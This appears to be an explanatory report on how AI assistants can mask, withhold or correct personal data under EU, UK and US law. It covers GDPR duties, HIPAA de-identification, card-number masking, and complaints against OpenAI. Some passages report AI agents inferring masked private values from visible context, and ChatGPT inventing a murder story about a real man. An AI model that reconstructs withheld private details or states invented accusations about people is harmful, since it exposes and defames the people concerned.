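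Even when a mask's label reveals nothing, the surrounding text can reveal the masked value. *TRAP* (2026), a test of whether AI agents protect private data while doing a task, masked every field that its researchers had labelled as private. Privacy scores levelled off a little above 90%, partly because models could work out masked values from visible ones. For example, a visible age and birth month reveal most of a masked date of birth. Some masks on images also failed to cover the whole value.

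Relationships are especially hard to mask. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives the example of a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. In a test on 20 prompts of this kind, a model classified at least 95% as still identifying the person or organisation after masking or rephrasing. That percentage is unreliable because the sample was tiny and the model was small. But the paper explains convincingly that the user wanted to ask about the relationship, so removing it would have made the prompt useless.

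*Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction* (Gusain and Leith, 2025) describes an approach that tries to remove all such clues by masking words until a sensitive set of texts looks the same as a safe one. Reaching a reasonable level of privacy can require masking almost 80% of the words.

### Partial release and Glomar replies

US freedom-of-information law has separate rules for withholding what a record says and withholding whether it exists. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency that withholds part of a record must still release any part it can reasonably separate, which the law calls "segregable". If a report on a factory accident includes a worker's medical history, the agency can black out the history but normally has to release the rest.

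The agency must also show how much it deleted and which exemption it relied on, at the place of the deletion if that is technically feasible. So the law requires some of the clues that placeholders give, namely length, type and position. These clues let the requester decide whether to challenge the deletion. But the agency may leave them out if they would harm the interest that the exemption protects.

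Sometimes the existence of a record is itself sensitive. An agency can then give a "Glomar" reply, neither confirming nor denying that it has any records. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records about the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency wouldn't say whether it had any. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency could reply this way, but required the CIA to justify its position publicly in as much detail as it could.

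Agencies also use Glomar replies to protect people's privacy. If the FBI confirmed that it had an investigation file on a private citizen, people might assume that the citizen was a criminal. The reply protects that person only if the FBI also gives it for people without files. If the FBI told everyone else that it had no records, a Glomar reply would reveal that a file exists.

Partial release suits most work inside the shop. The clerk already knows that Marta complained, so refusing to summarise the complaint would protect her no more than masking her illness would. The mask should show that something is missing, so the clerk can ask a supervisor if the missing part might affect the refund. If the label [ILLNESS] reveals too much, the shop can use [PRIVATE] instead.

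A Glomar reply is better when an outsider could learn something from the existence of a record. An addiction clinic's assistant shouldn't tell a caller that Marta's file is confidential, because that confirms she has one. It also shouldn't lie by saying she isn't a patient. "I can't say whether anyone is a patient here" is true in either case. Ordinary software should send that reply before the assistant searches the records, so that the model has no search result to reveal, even indirectly.

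The standard reply withholds information from people with good reasons to ask, such as a sister trying to find out where Marta is. Marta herself needs a real answer when she calls about an appointment. The clinic therefore has to check who is calling before the assistant looks anything up, and give the standard reply to everyone who fails the check, whether or not the person they asked about is a patient.

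## Does masking or refusing satisfy the GDPR?

Masking and refusing satisfy only part of the GDPR. They limit who sees personal data, but the law also covers how it is collected, stored and corrected, and filtering the output changes none of that. It is still unsettled whether blocking a false statement can replace correcting it.

The duties fall mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The shop is the controller for Marta's complaint, and the company running the model is usually its "processor", which acts on the shop's instructions. When a member of the public asks ChatGPT about a stranger, OpenAI is the controller.

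Processing covers almost anything an organisation does with data. Article 4(2) lists collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing, among others. The assistant has therefore already processed the data about Marta's illness before a filter hides it from the clerk.

### Eight duties

| Duty | Masking or rewriting | Refusing or blocking | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis (Article 6, plus Article 9 for health data) | Reduces the effect on the person | Reduces the effect on the person | A legal ground for having the data |
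| Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) | Fewer details reach the provider or the reader | No details reach the reader, even necessary ones | Limits on what the operator collects and keeps |
| Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d)) | Hides a false detail, but surrogates add new ones | Hides the false statement | Correcting or deleting the source |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Corrects nothing | Corrects nothing | A true record |
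| Erasure (Article 17) | Hides the data | Hides the data | Deletion from files, logs and perhaps the model |
| Access (Article 15) | Protects other people mentioned in the copy | Can get in the way | The person's own copy |
| Data protection by design (Article 25) | Counts as a safeguard | Counts as a safeguard | Evidence that it works |
| Security (Article 32) | Counts as a safeguard | Counts as a safeguard | Protection for the originals, keys and logs |

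Companies that train or run models mostly rely on "legitimate interests" as their lawful basis. This basis applies only if the company has a legitimate interest and needs the data to pursue it, and the person's own interests don't outweigh that interest. Output filters help with the last condition, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, lists them among the measures that can reduce the effect on people. But hiding a detail doesn't show that the company needed it.

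Processing Marta's diagnosis also requires an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests isn't one. She volunteered the diagnosis to explain why the fridge matters, but that probably isn't explicit consent to having an AI model analyse it. The shop would do better to mask the diagnosis before the complaint reaches the model than to mask it in the summary.

Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Blocking looks more like "restriction" under Article 18, in which the controller keeps the data but stops using it. People can demand restriction while the controller checks a disputed fact, or choose it over erasure when the processing was unlawful. Because the person makes that choice, a company will struggle to argue that someone who asked for a correction should accept a block.

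Article 17 lets people demand erasure on several grounds, for instance when the controller no longer needs the data. If Marta has such a ground, the shop must check the assistant's memory, its logs, the ticket system and the table that links [PERSON_1] to her name. A blocklist complicates erasure because a company that promises never to output Fernando's phone number has to keep some record of it. A keyed hash would let the software detect the number without storing it in readable form, but the hash is still personal data for a company that can link it to him.

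Masking works well for access requests. Marta can ask for a copy of her data, but under Article 15(4) the copy must not harm other people's rights, so the shop may need to mask her neighbour's address. It can't normally mask Marta's own details. If the assistant refuses to discuss them because it can't verify who she is, the shop must give her another way to make the request, and it usually has a month to reply.

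Articles 25 and 32 list pseudonymisation as a possible safeguard, but neither sets a minimum recall. The controller has to choose measures that fit the risk and be able to demonstrate compliance. A shop that relies on a filter therefore needs results from testing it on its own complaints. If the filter fails and the assistant shows Marta's file to another customer, the shop has a personal data breach. Under Article 33, it must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put her at risk.

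### When masked text stops being personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so masking that made the data anonymous would end most of these duties. But most masking is only pseudonymisation, which Article 4(5) defines as processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a person without additional information, which is kept separately and securely. A typical example is replacing Marta's name with [PERSON_1] and storing the link between the two elsewhere.

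Deleting the link doesn't necessarily make the text anonymous. Under Recital 26, text is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and available technology. AI agents have made identification cheap, so text that once passed this test may now fail it.

In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified whose means of identifying people count, in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. Some of the people who had commented complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with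 them.

The Court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte, if the coding really prevents that recipient from identifying the authors. But an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it. The SRB knew who the authors were at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU bodies, which has the same definition of personal data.

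A masked complaint is still personal data for the shop, because the shop has the key and the orders. It may not be personal data for the model provider if the detector missed nothing important and the provider has no realistic way to identify Marta. Either way, the shop's privacy notice must tell customers that it passes their data to such a provider.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

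Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a model contains no personal data. It said a model stores fragments of words and statistical links between them, none of which identifies anyone. It considered the attacks needed to recover training data disproportionately difficult, and said a correct detail in an answer may be a coincidence. On this view, people can use their rights, such as correction and erasure, against prompts and answers but not against the model, so controlling the answers is enough.

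The point about coincidence is sound, as the guessable email addresses in earlier studies show. The argument about fragments is weaker. A compressed file has no readable names either, but it still holds the data because ordinary software can recover it. Models can also reproduce repeated details very accurately when the prompt contains enough of the source.

The EDPB made recovery the test in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December at the Irish authority's request. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

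- the likelihood of extracting personal data in the training set directly from the model
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

National authorities apply this test case by case. They look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, what it did to limit memorization, and how well the model resists known attacks. A low average disclosure rate isn't very reassuring. If a model trained on a million people's details reveals them for one person in 10,000, it exposes 100 people, and anyone whose details appeared on hundreds of pages is likely to be among them.

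An output filter reduces only the second likelihood. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, so filters matter more when people can reach the model only through a company's servers.

The French authority, CNIL, gives filters a larger role. In its July 2025 guidance, it applies the EDPB's test to the model, but accepts that a system built on a model that fails the test may still fall outside the GDPR. The system's safeguards would have to make extracting personal data very unlikely, and the company would have to test them. In its February 2025 guidance on people's rights, CNIL accepts effective output filters when retraining would be disproportionate. It prefers filters that apply general rules against producing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained.

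The table applies the three positions to a request from Marta to erase a phone number that a model has memorized.

| Authority | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Hamburg | Keep the number out of answers. The model can stay as it is. |
| EDPB | Treat the model as containing her data if someone could extract the number by reasonable means, and then deal with her request on that basis. |
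| CNIL | Retrain the model if that is proportionate. Otherwise, use a filter that demonstrably works. |

None of these documents binds a court. Hamburg called its paper a contribution to discussion, and the EDPB's opinion is a guide to how national authorities should reason.

### Can a company block what it can't correct?

The Vienna campaign group noyb has asked regulators this question twice. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It said it could block answers about the complainant, but couldn't block the date without hiding other information too.

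OpenAI's objection has some merit, since the public has good reasons to look up public figures. Noyb answers that the accuracy principle has no exception for systems that are hard to correct, and that a company shouldn't use a product to generate information about individuals if it can't make that information accurate.

Instead of a total block, the model could say that it doesn't know the birth date and answer everything else. The answer still wouldn't contain the true date. But noyb said the date wasn't available online, and someone whose birth date isn't online may well prefer "I don't know".

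The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

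In its complaint to Norway's authority, noyb (2025) alleged a breach of Article 5(1)(d). According to its case page, noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. It also rejects the defence that ChatGPT warns users about mistakes. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* quotes noyb's argument that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer.

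OpenAI told reporters that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that adding web search had since made the product more accurate. Noyb accepted that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but said the false information might remain in the model.

Deletion is a strange remedy if the model made the story up. Opinion 28/2024 doesn't resolve this, because it addresses whether people can recover training data, and an invented crime was presumably never in that data. The regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI took "every reasonable step" to correct the error. Web search is a better step than blocking Holmen's name because it can give readers true information about him, but it doesn't protect him when the model answers without searching.

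Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now handles both complaints because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. Noyb's page on the Holmen case lists it as pending 20 months after filing, and the latest update there is from June 2025. Noyb's page on the birth date case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint reached a DPC complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending 19 months after filing.

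Complaints can also end without a ruling. In the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2026), a Dutch complaint about OpenAI's Irish company ended in a settlement and a withdrawal. A settlement may give the complainant what they wanted, but other companies can't learn from it whether a block satisfies the GDPR.

### Italy's fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports, and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

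The court ruled only on jurisdiction. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains the reasoning in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, about nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024. The court disagreed and held that the case should have moved to Ireland.

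The allegations are therefore still open, and ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take them up. They concern the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, an unreported data breach and an information campaign that OpenAI failed to run. None of them concerns accuracy, so upholding the fine wouldn't have shown whether blocking can replace correction.

### A draft rule on keeping sensitive data out of answers

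In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for sensitive data that AI developers collect unintentionally. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* breaks the proposal into three steps. Developers should avoid collecting such data, erase it if they find it, and, if erasure would take disproportionate effort, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

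The member states have been rewriting this in the Council. A February draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), gives the example of memorized data that a developer could remove only by re-engineering the model. Under a stricter draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), erasure must be impossible or require "manifestly disproportionate effort", and the company must document its assessment and monitor whether its protection works.

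The May draft also excludes sensitive data that the company collects through prompts. It could cover an illness of Marta's that a model memorized from a web page, but not the illness mentioned in the complaint that the clerk pastes into a prompt.

Such a rule would expressly let a company keep data out of answers instead of removing it from the model. But it would lift only the Article 9 ban. The company would still need a lawful basis, and Marta could still ask for erasure. Many companies would also need better filters, because standard detectors often miss mentions of illness.

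EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the exception would weaken protection for sensitive data, including data that a system infers. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS asked for the exception's scope to be clearer, according to the slides in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

The Council also wants to help companies judge when pseudonymised data is no longer personal data for a recipient. It rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data, which the head of the EDPS said "would significantly narrow the concept", as White reports. In its May draft, the Council instead asks the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. The shop could use that opinion to work out what it has to mask before a complaint stops being personal data for its model provider.

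A more contentious article, 88bis, deals with the lawful basis for AI. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls it "digital expropriation" in noyb's October 2026 press release *AI* and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights. In a milder account, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the journalist Tomas Rudl reports that the legal basis would still be legitimate interests under Article 6, which he calls shaky, and that people would keep a right to object.

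None of this is law yet. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report in June, which MLex summarises in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can start only after that.

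### The UK's approach

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with nearly the same duties. In guidance on anonymisation published in March 2025, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that the same data can be personal for an organisation that holds the key and anonymous for one that doesn't. The Court of Justice later took a similar view in *EDPS v SRB*. The ICO suggests asking whether a "motivated intruder", a determined person with no specialist skills, could identify someone.

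The ICO accepts in its guidance on AI that some models contain personal data, and that a request for correction or erasure may mean retraining such a model. It put that guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

The clearest difference is in the ICO's approach to accuracy. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it said that how accurate a system must be depends on its purpose. A tool that helps game designers invent storylines doesn't necessarily need accurate outputs, but one that summarises customer complaints does. By that standard, "Karin Holm has asthma" would be unacceptable in the clerk's summary, but the shop could use it in a training exercise for new staff.

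## What do health, payment, education and other sector laws require?

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation, but the United States has no general federal privacy law. US privacy rules depend mainly on who holds the data. If Marta's clinic is American, a health privacy law covers her doctor's note about her diabetes but not the shop's complaint file that mentions the same illness, because a shop isn't a healthcare provider.

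The laws also make different demands. A filter that masks everything can satisfy one of them and break another.

| Law or standard | Remove | Limit | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (health) | Identifiers, before text can leave the law's protection | Staff see what their work requires | Patients' own records |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | The middle digits of a displayed card number | Only staff with a business need see the rest | No duty |
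| GLBA (finance) | No general duty | Customers can opt out of some sharing | No duty |
| FERPA (education) | Other students' details in a shared record | School staff need an educational reason | Records, to parents or adult students |
| COPPA (children under 13 online) | Data the service no longer needs | Parents must consent first | Children's data, to parents |
| CCPA (California) | Data collected from the person, on request | People can restrict some uses | The person's own data |

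### De-identifying a clinical note

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that runs an AI model on a clinic's records normally counts as one of these contractors. The law protects information that identifies a patient and relates to health, care or payment. For example, guidance from HHS, the US health department, explains that HIPAA doesn't protect a phone number in a phone book but does protect one listed beside the fact that its owner attended a certain clinic.

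HIPAA stops protecting text once the clinic has de-identified it. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two ways to do this:

- Under "Safe Harbor", the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.
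- Under "expert determination", a qualified person finds that the risk of the expected recipient identifying the patient is "very small", and documents why.

Suppose the clinic wants to share this invented note with researchers who study insulin storage:

> Marta Lindqvist, 46, is the state's only lighthouse keeper. Her ZIP code is 55698 and her SSN ends in 6789. Dr Okafor saw her on March 3, 2026. She has had type 1 diabetes since 1991. Her blood glucose was 480 after her insulin spoiled in a faulty fridge. Her mother Ingrid, 93, called the ambulance.

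| Detail | Safe Harbor | Expert determination (one possible result) |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Lindqvist | Remove | Remove |
| 46 | Keep, because only ages over 89 are restricted | 45 to 49 |
| The state's only lighthouse keeper | Remove, as a unique characteristic | Works at a remote site |
| ZIP 55698 | 000 | Rural area |
| SSN ending 6789 | Remove | Remove |
| March 3, 2026 | 2026 | March 2026 |
| Dr Okafor | May stay | Remove |
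| Diabetes since 1991, glucose 480, spoiled insulin | Keep | Keep |
| Ingrid, 93 | Her mother, 90 or older | A relative |

Safe Harbor normally allows the first three digits of a ZIP code, but not if the area they cover has 20,000 or fewer people. HHS lists 556 as such an area, but its list uses 2000 census figures, so the clinic would have to check newer figures.

The lighthouse keeper's job is the hardest item for software to detect, because it contains no name or number and standard detectors have no category for it. HHS gives a similar example, a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University".

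The clinic can put a code such as [PATIENT_1] in the note so that it can find Marta's record again. It can't derive the code from her details or share the key that links the code to her, so it can't use her initials or a hash made without a secret key. An expert can approve a hash made with a secret key if the clinic doesn't share that key.

### What the clinic knows, and what it should expect

The clinic can remove all 18 kinds of identifier and still fail Safe Harbor's condition about actual knowledge. If a newspaper had reported the lighthouse keeper's medical emergency and the clinic knew this, the story about the fridge and the ambulance could identify her, so the clinic would have to remove the story too.

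However, HHS interprets actual knowledge narrowly. A clinic doesn't have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies about re-identification, since HHS doesn't expect clinics to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills. So the recent experiments with AI agents don't by themselves make it unlawful to share a note de-identified under Safe Harbor. The GDPR's test for anonymous data takes account of available technology, so the same note could count as de-identified in the US and still be personal data in Europe.

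Removing or shortening the details that Safe Harbor covers makes it much harder to identify people by simple matching. Full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out most US residents, but HHS cites an estimate that birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out only about 0.04%. That estimate covers just those three fields. A doctor's narrative adds many more clues, and HHS warns that such narratives may readily allow identification.

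HHS applies the same Safe Harbor standard to free text as to tables. The clinic must remove any listed identifier that is recognisable as one. An ambiguous "Newark, NJ" can stay if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or the site of a car accident. Safe Harbor permits no misses, so a detector that finds 98% of identifiers will leave some notes that fail the standard.

Expert determination probably suits automatic masking better, because the expert can measure how much the software misses and include that in the risk. HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk. The expert considers what the recipient could match the text against, and how easily. In one of HHS's examples, voter lists are free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, which makes the same patient data riskier to share in North Carolina.

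Experts use measures such as k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k people on the details a recipient could look up. HHS illustrates k = 2 with four patients. It replaces their exact ages with "under 30" or "over 30", shortens their ZIP codes and removes the sex field, so that each patient matches one other on these details. HHS doesn't prescribe a value for k. Experts can also replace values with invented ones, like the surrogates used in clinical notes.

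HIPAA sets no expiry date for an expert's decision that data is de-identified, but HHS notes that some experts put time limits on their certifications because technology and available data change. AI agents can identify people with little effort, which is a good reason to keep those limits short.

Researchers who need exact dates have a third option, called a limited data set. It leaves out names, phone numbers and most other direct identifiers but can keep towns, ZIP codes and full dates. HIPAA still protects this data. Recipients can use it only for research, public health or healthcare operations, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

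### The same note for four readers

De-identification is usually unsuitable inside a clinic because staff need to know whose record they are reading. HIPAA instead limits most uses of health information to the "minimum necessary".

| Who asks the assistant | What it should show |
|---|---|
| A billing clerk | The visit date, treatment and insurance details, but not the story about the fridge |
| A doctor at another hospital who is treating Marta | Whatever the doctor asks for, because the limit doesn't apply to requests for treatment |
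| Marta | Her own record, after an identity check |
| A caller who fails the identity check | Nothing |

The clinic must decide which groups of staff need which categories of information, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access to those categories. It can't use a whole medical record unless the task specifically justifies it. If an assistant loads Marta's entire file to answer a billing question, it has probably used too much information, even if it masks most of the file in its answer. It is safer to restrict what the assistant can retrieve for each staff role.

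### When withholding breaks the law

HIPAA gives patients a right to inspect and copy their records for as long as the clinic keeps them, under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026). If a privacy filter stops Marta from getting her own test results and the clinic gives her no other way to get them in time, the clinic violates HIPAA.

HHS explains that the right covers medical and billing records, test reports, case notes and anything else the clinic uses to make decisions about patients. That last group would include an AI-written summary of Marta's history if her doctors rely on it. But the clinic doesn't have to create new explanations or analyses, so its assistant can decline to interpret her glucose reading as long as she can get the reading itself.

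Patients have no right, however, to a therapist's separately kept psychotherapy notes or to material the clinic compiled for a lawsuit. The clinic can also withhold information that someone other than a healthcare provider gave in confidence, if releasing it would probably reveal the source. If Ingrid had privately told the clinic that her daughter was skipping insulin, masking that passage could be lawful.

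In March 2025, HHS fined Oregon Health & Science University $200,000 for failing to provide a patient's records on time. HHS settled with Azul Vision on 27 August 2026. According to Fisher's *Record Access Remains an Issue* (2026), this was the first right-of-access settlement of the year, and HHS's privacy settlements have slowed considerably over the past year and a half.

A new rule will cut the time clinics have to respond from 30 days to 15 calendar days, with one possible extension of 30 days, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. HHS published the rule on 19 November 2026 and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Clinics then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027.

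The rule also covers sending records to health apps that patients choose. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that the head of HHS's civil rights office is "convinced" the rule will improve data sharing. But HIPAA usually stops applying once the record reaches an app that isn't run on behalf of a clinic or insurer. If Marta sends her file to a consumer chatbot, her protection depends mainly on other laws and the company's promises.

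### Which card digits can an assistant show?

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is an industry standard, not a statute. The major card companies founded the council that writes it, and shops agree to follow it in their contracts with banks and payment companies. A few states give it legal force. Nevada, for instance, requires businesses that accept cards to comply.

Under requirement 3.4.1 of version 4.0.1, published in 2024, a displayed card number can show at most the bank identification number and the last four digits. Only people with a legitimate business need can see more. The bank identification number is the first six or eight digits, so the test card 4111 1111 1111 1111 could appear in either of these forms:

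- With a six-digit bank number: 4111 11** **** 1111
- With an eight-digit bank number: 4111 1111 **** 1111

The second form hides only four digits, which have 10,000 possible combinations. The Luhn check rules out nine in ten, leaving 1,000. With six hidden digits, 100,000 would remain after the check. A thief would usually still need the expiry date and security code, but an assistant has no reason to show the maximum when the last four digits are enough for Marta to recognise her card.

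If Marta types her full card number into the chat, the shop must make it unreadable wherever it's stored, including in the assistant's logs, as well as masking it on screen. The shop can't keep her three-digit security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even encrypted. The software should therefore remove both before saving the conversation.

### Banks, schools and children's services

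The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) of 1999 requires banks and other financial companies to tell customers how they share data, let them opt out of some sharing with outside companies, and keep the data secure. It has little to do with how an assistant words its answers. A bank's assistant can tell a customer her balance once it has verified who she is. The law also makes it a crime to obtain customer information by pretending to be someone else, so bank assistants need an identity check that an impostor can't pass just by sounding convincing.

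The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education funding. HHS notes that HIPAA's protection excludes education records covered by FERPA, so an assistant that handles a school nurse's files may have to follow FERPA instead.

Schools generally need written consent to release a student's records. They don't need it to share records with staff who have a legitimate educational interest. They can also release "directory information", such as names and sports teams, unless the family has opted out. Parents can inspect their child's records, and this right passes to students when they turn 18 or enter college. The school has up to 45 days to respond to a request. If a record describes a fight between two pupils, each parent can see only the part about their own child, so the school may have to mask the rest.

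Under FERPA, information is also personally identifiable when the school reasonably believes that the requester knows which student the record concerns. Suppose a reporter asks how a school punished the boy who broke the mayor's window, and the assistant replies "[STUDENT_1] was suspended for three days." The placeholder doesn't protect the boy's identity if the reporter already knows who broke the window. Few masking tools account for what the requester knows, because they check the text but not the question.

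The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services aimed at children under 13 and to services whose operators know they are collecting data from a child that age. These services generally need a parent's consent before they collect the data. Filtering a child's address out of the AI's answer comes too late to meet this requirement, because the service collects the address when the child types it.

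The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Services must now get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC doesn't consider disclosure for AI training integral. Services also can't keep children's data indefinitely, including old chats that might help improve a filter.

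Under COPPA, a service that lets children post publicly doesn't count as collecting the personal data in their posts if it takes reasonable measures to delete "all or virtually all" of it before publication and also deletes it from its own records. This standard is more forgiving than HIPAA's Safe Harbor, but a service that masks the post and keeps the original doesn't meet it.

### Does California treat a model as holding personal data?

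The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers larger for-profit businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. It exempts much of the information that HIPAA and GLBA cover. AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". California has therefore rejected, at least for such systems, the Hamburg authority's view that only prompts and answers contain personal data.

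This doesn't mean that Marta could make a developer delete everything its model knows about her, even if she lived in California. The right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from her:

| How Marta's phone number reached the model | Can she demand deletion? |
|---|---|
| She typed it into the chatbot, and the company trained on the conversation | Yes, unless an exception applies |
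| The company copied it from someone else's web page | Probably not |
| She had made it public herself | Usually not, because the CCPA excludes publicly available information |

State regulations let a business delete data by erasing it, de-identifying it or combining it into group statistics. This is easy in a customer database, but erasing data from a model could require retraining it because current unlearning methods are unreliable.

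AB 1008 doesn't mention filters, so it's unclear whether an output filter is enough. A company might argue that it is, because the law refers to AI systems and a system with a perfect filter can't output the number, but the number would still be in the model.

The right to correction is broader in one respect: it covers inaccurate data that a business maintains about someone, wherever the data came from. The business can delete the disputed data instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the person or if the person agrees. For someone in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position, deleting a false murder story would be as good as correcting it. The company could argue that it doesn't "maintain" a story its model generated on the spot. That argument is weaker if the model generates the same story whenever someone asks.

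A separate California law, the Delete Act, partly covers data collected from other sources. Since 1 August 2026, data brokers have had to act on deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website. This could remove Marta's number from the brokers' lists before an assistant finds it there, but it won't remove a copy that a model has already memorized.

### Promises about privacy

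Even where no sector law applies, a company can break the law by making false claims about its filter. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that promises "We remove all personal information before it reaches the AI" risks violating Section 5 if its detector misses addresses.

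In a 2025 action, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was right only 53% of the time on general content. Detectors of personal data can also do much worse on other text than on benchmarks, so companies that quote a benchmark figure should explain what it measured.

The FTC also takes action against health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023, it accused GoodRx, a prescription discount service, of sharing users' health data with advertising companies despite promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures.

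The FTC can also seek remedies much stronger than filtering a model's output. It alleged that Everalbum, a photo app, kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found that either company broke the law or misled anyone about privacy.
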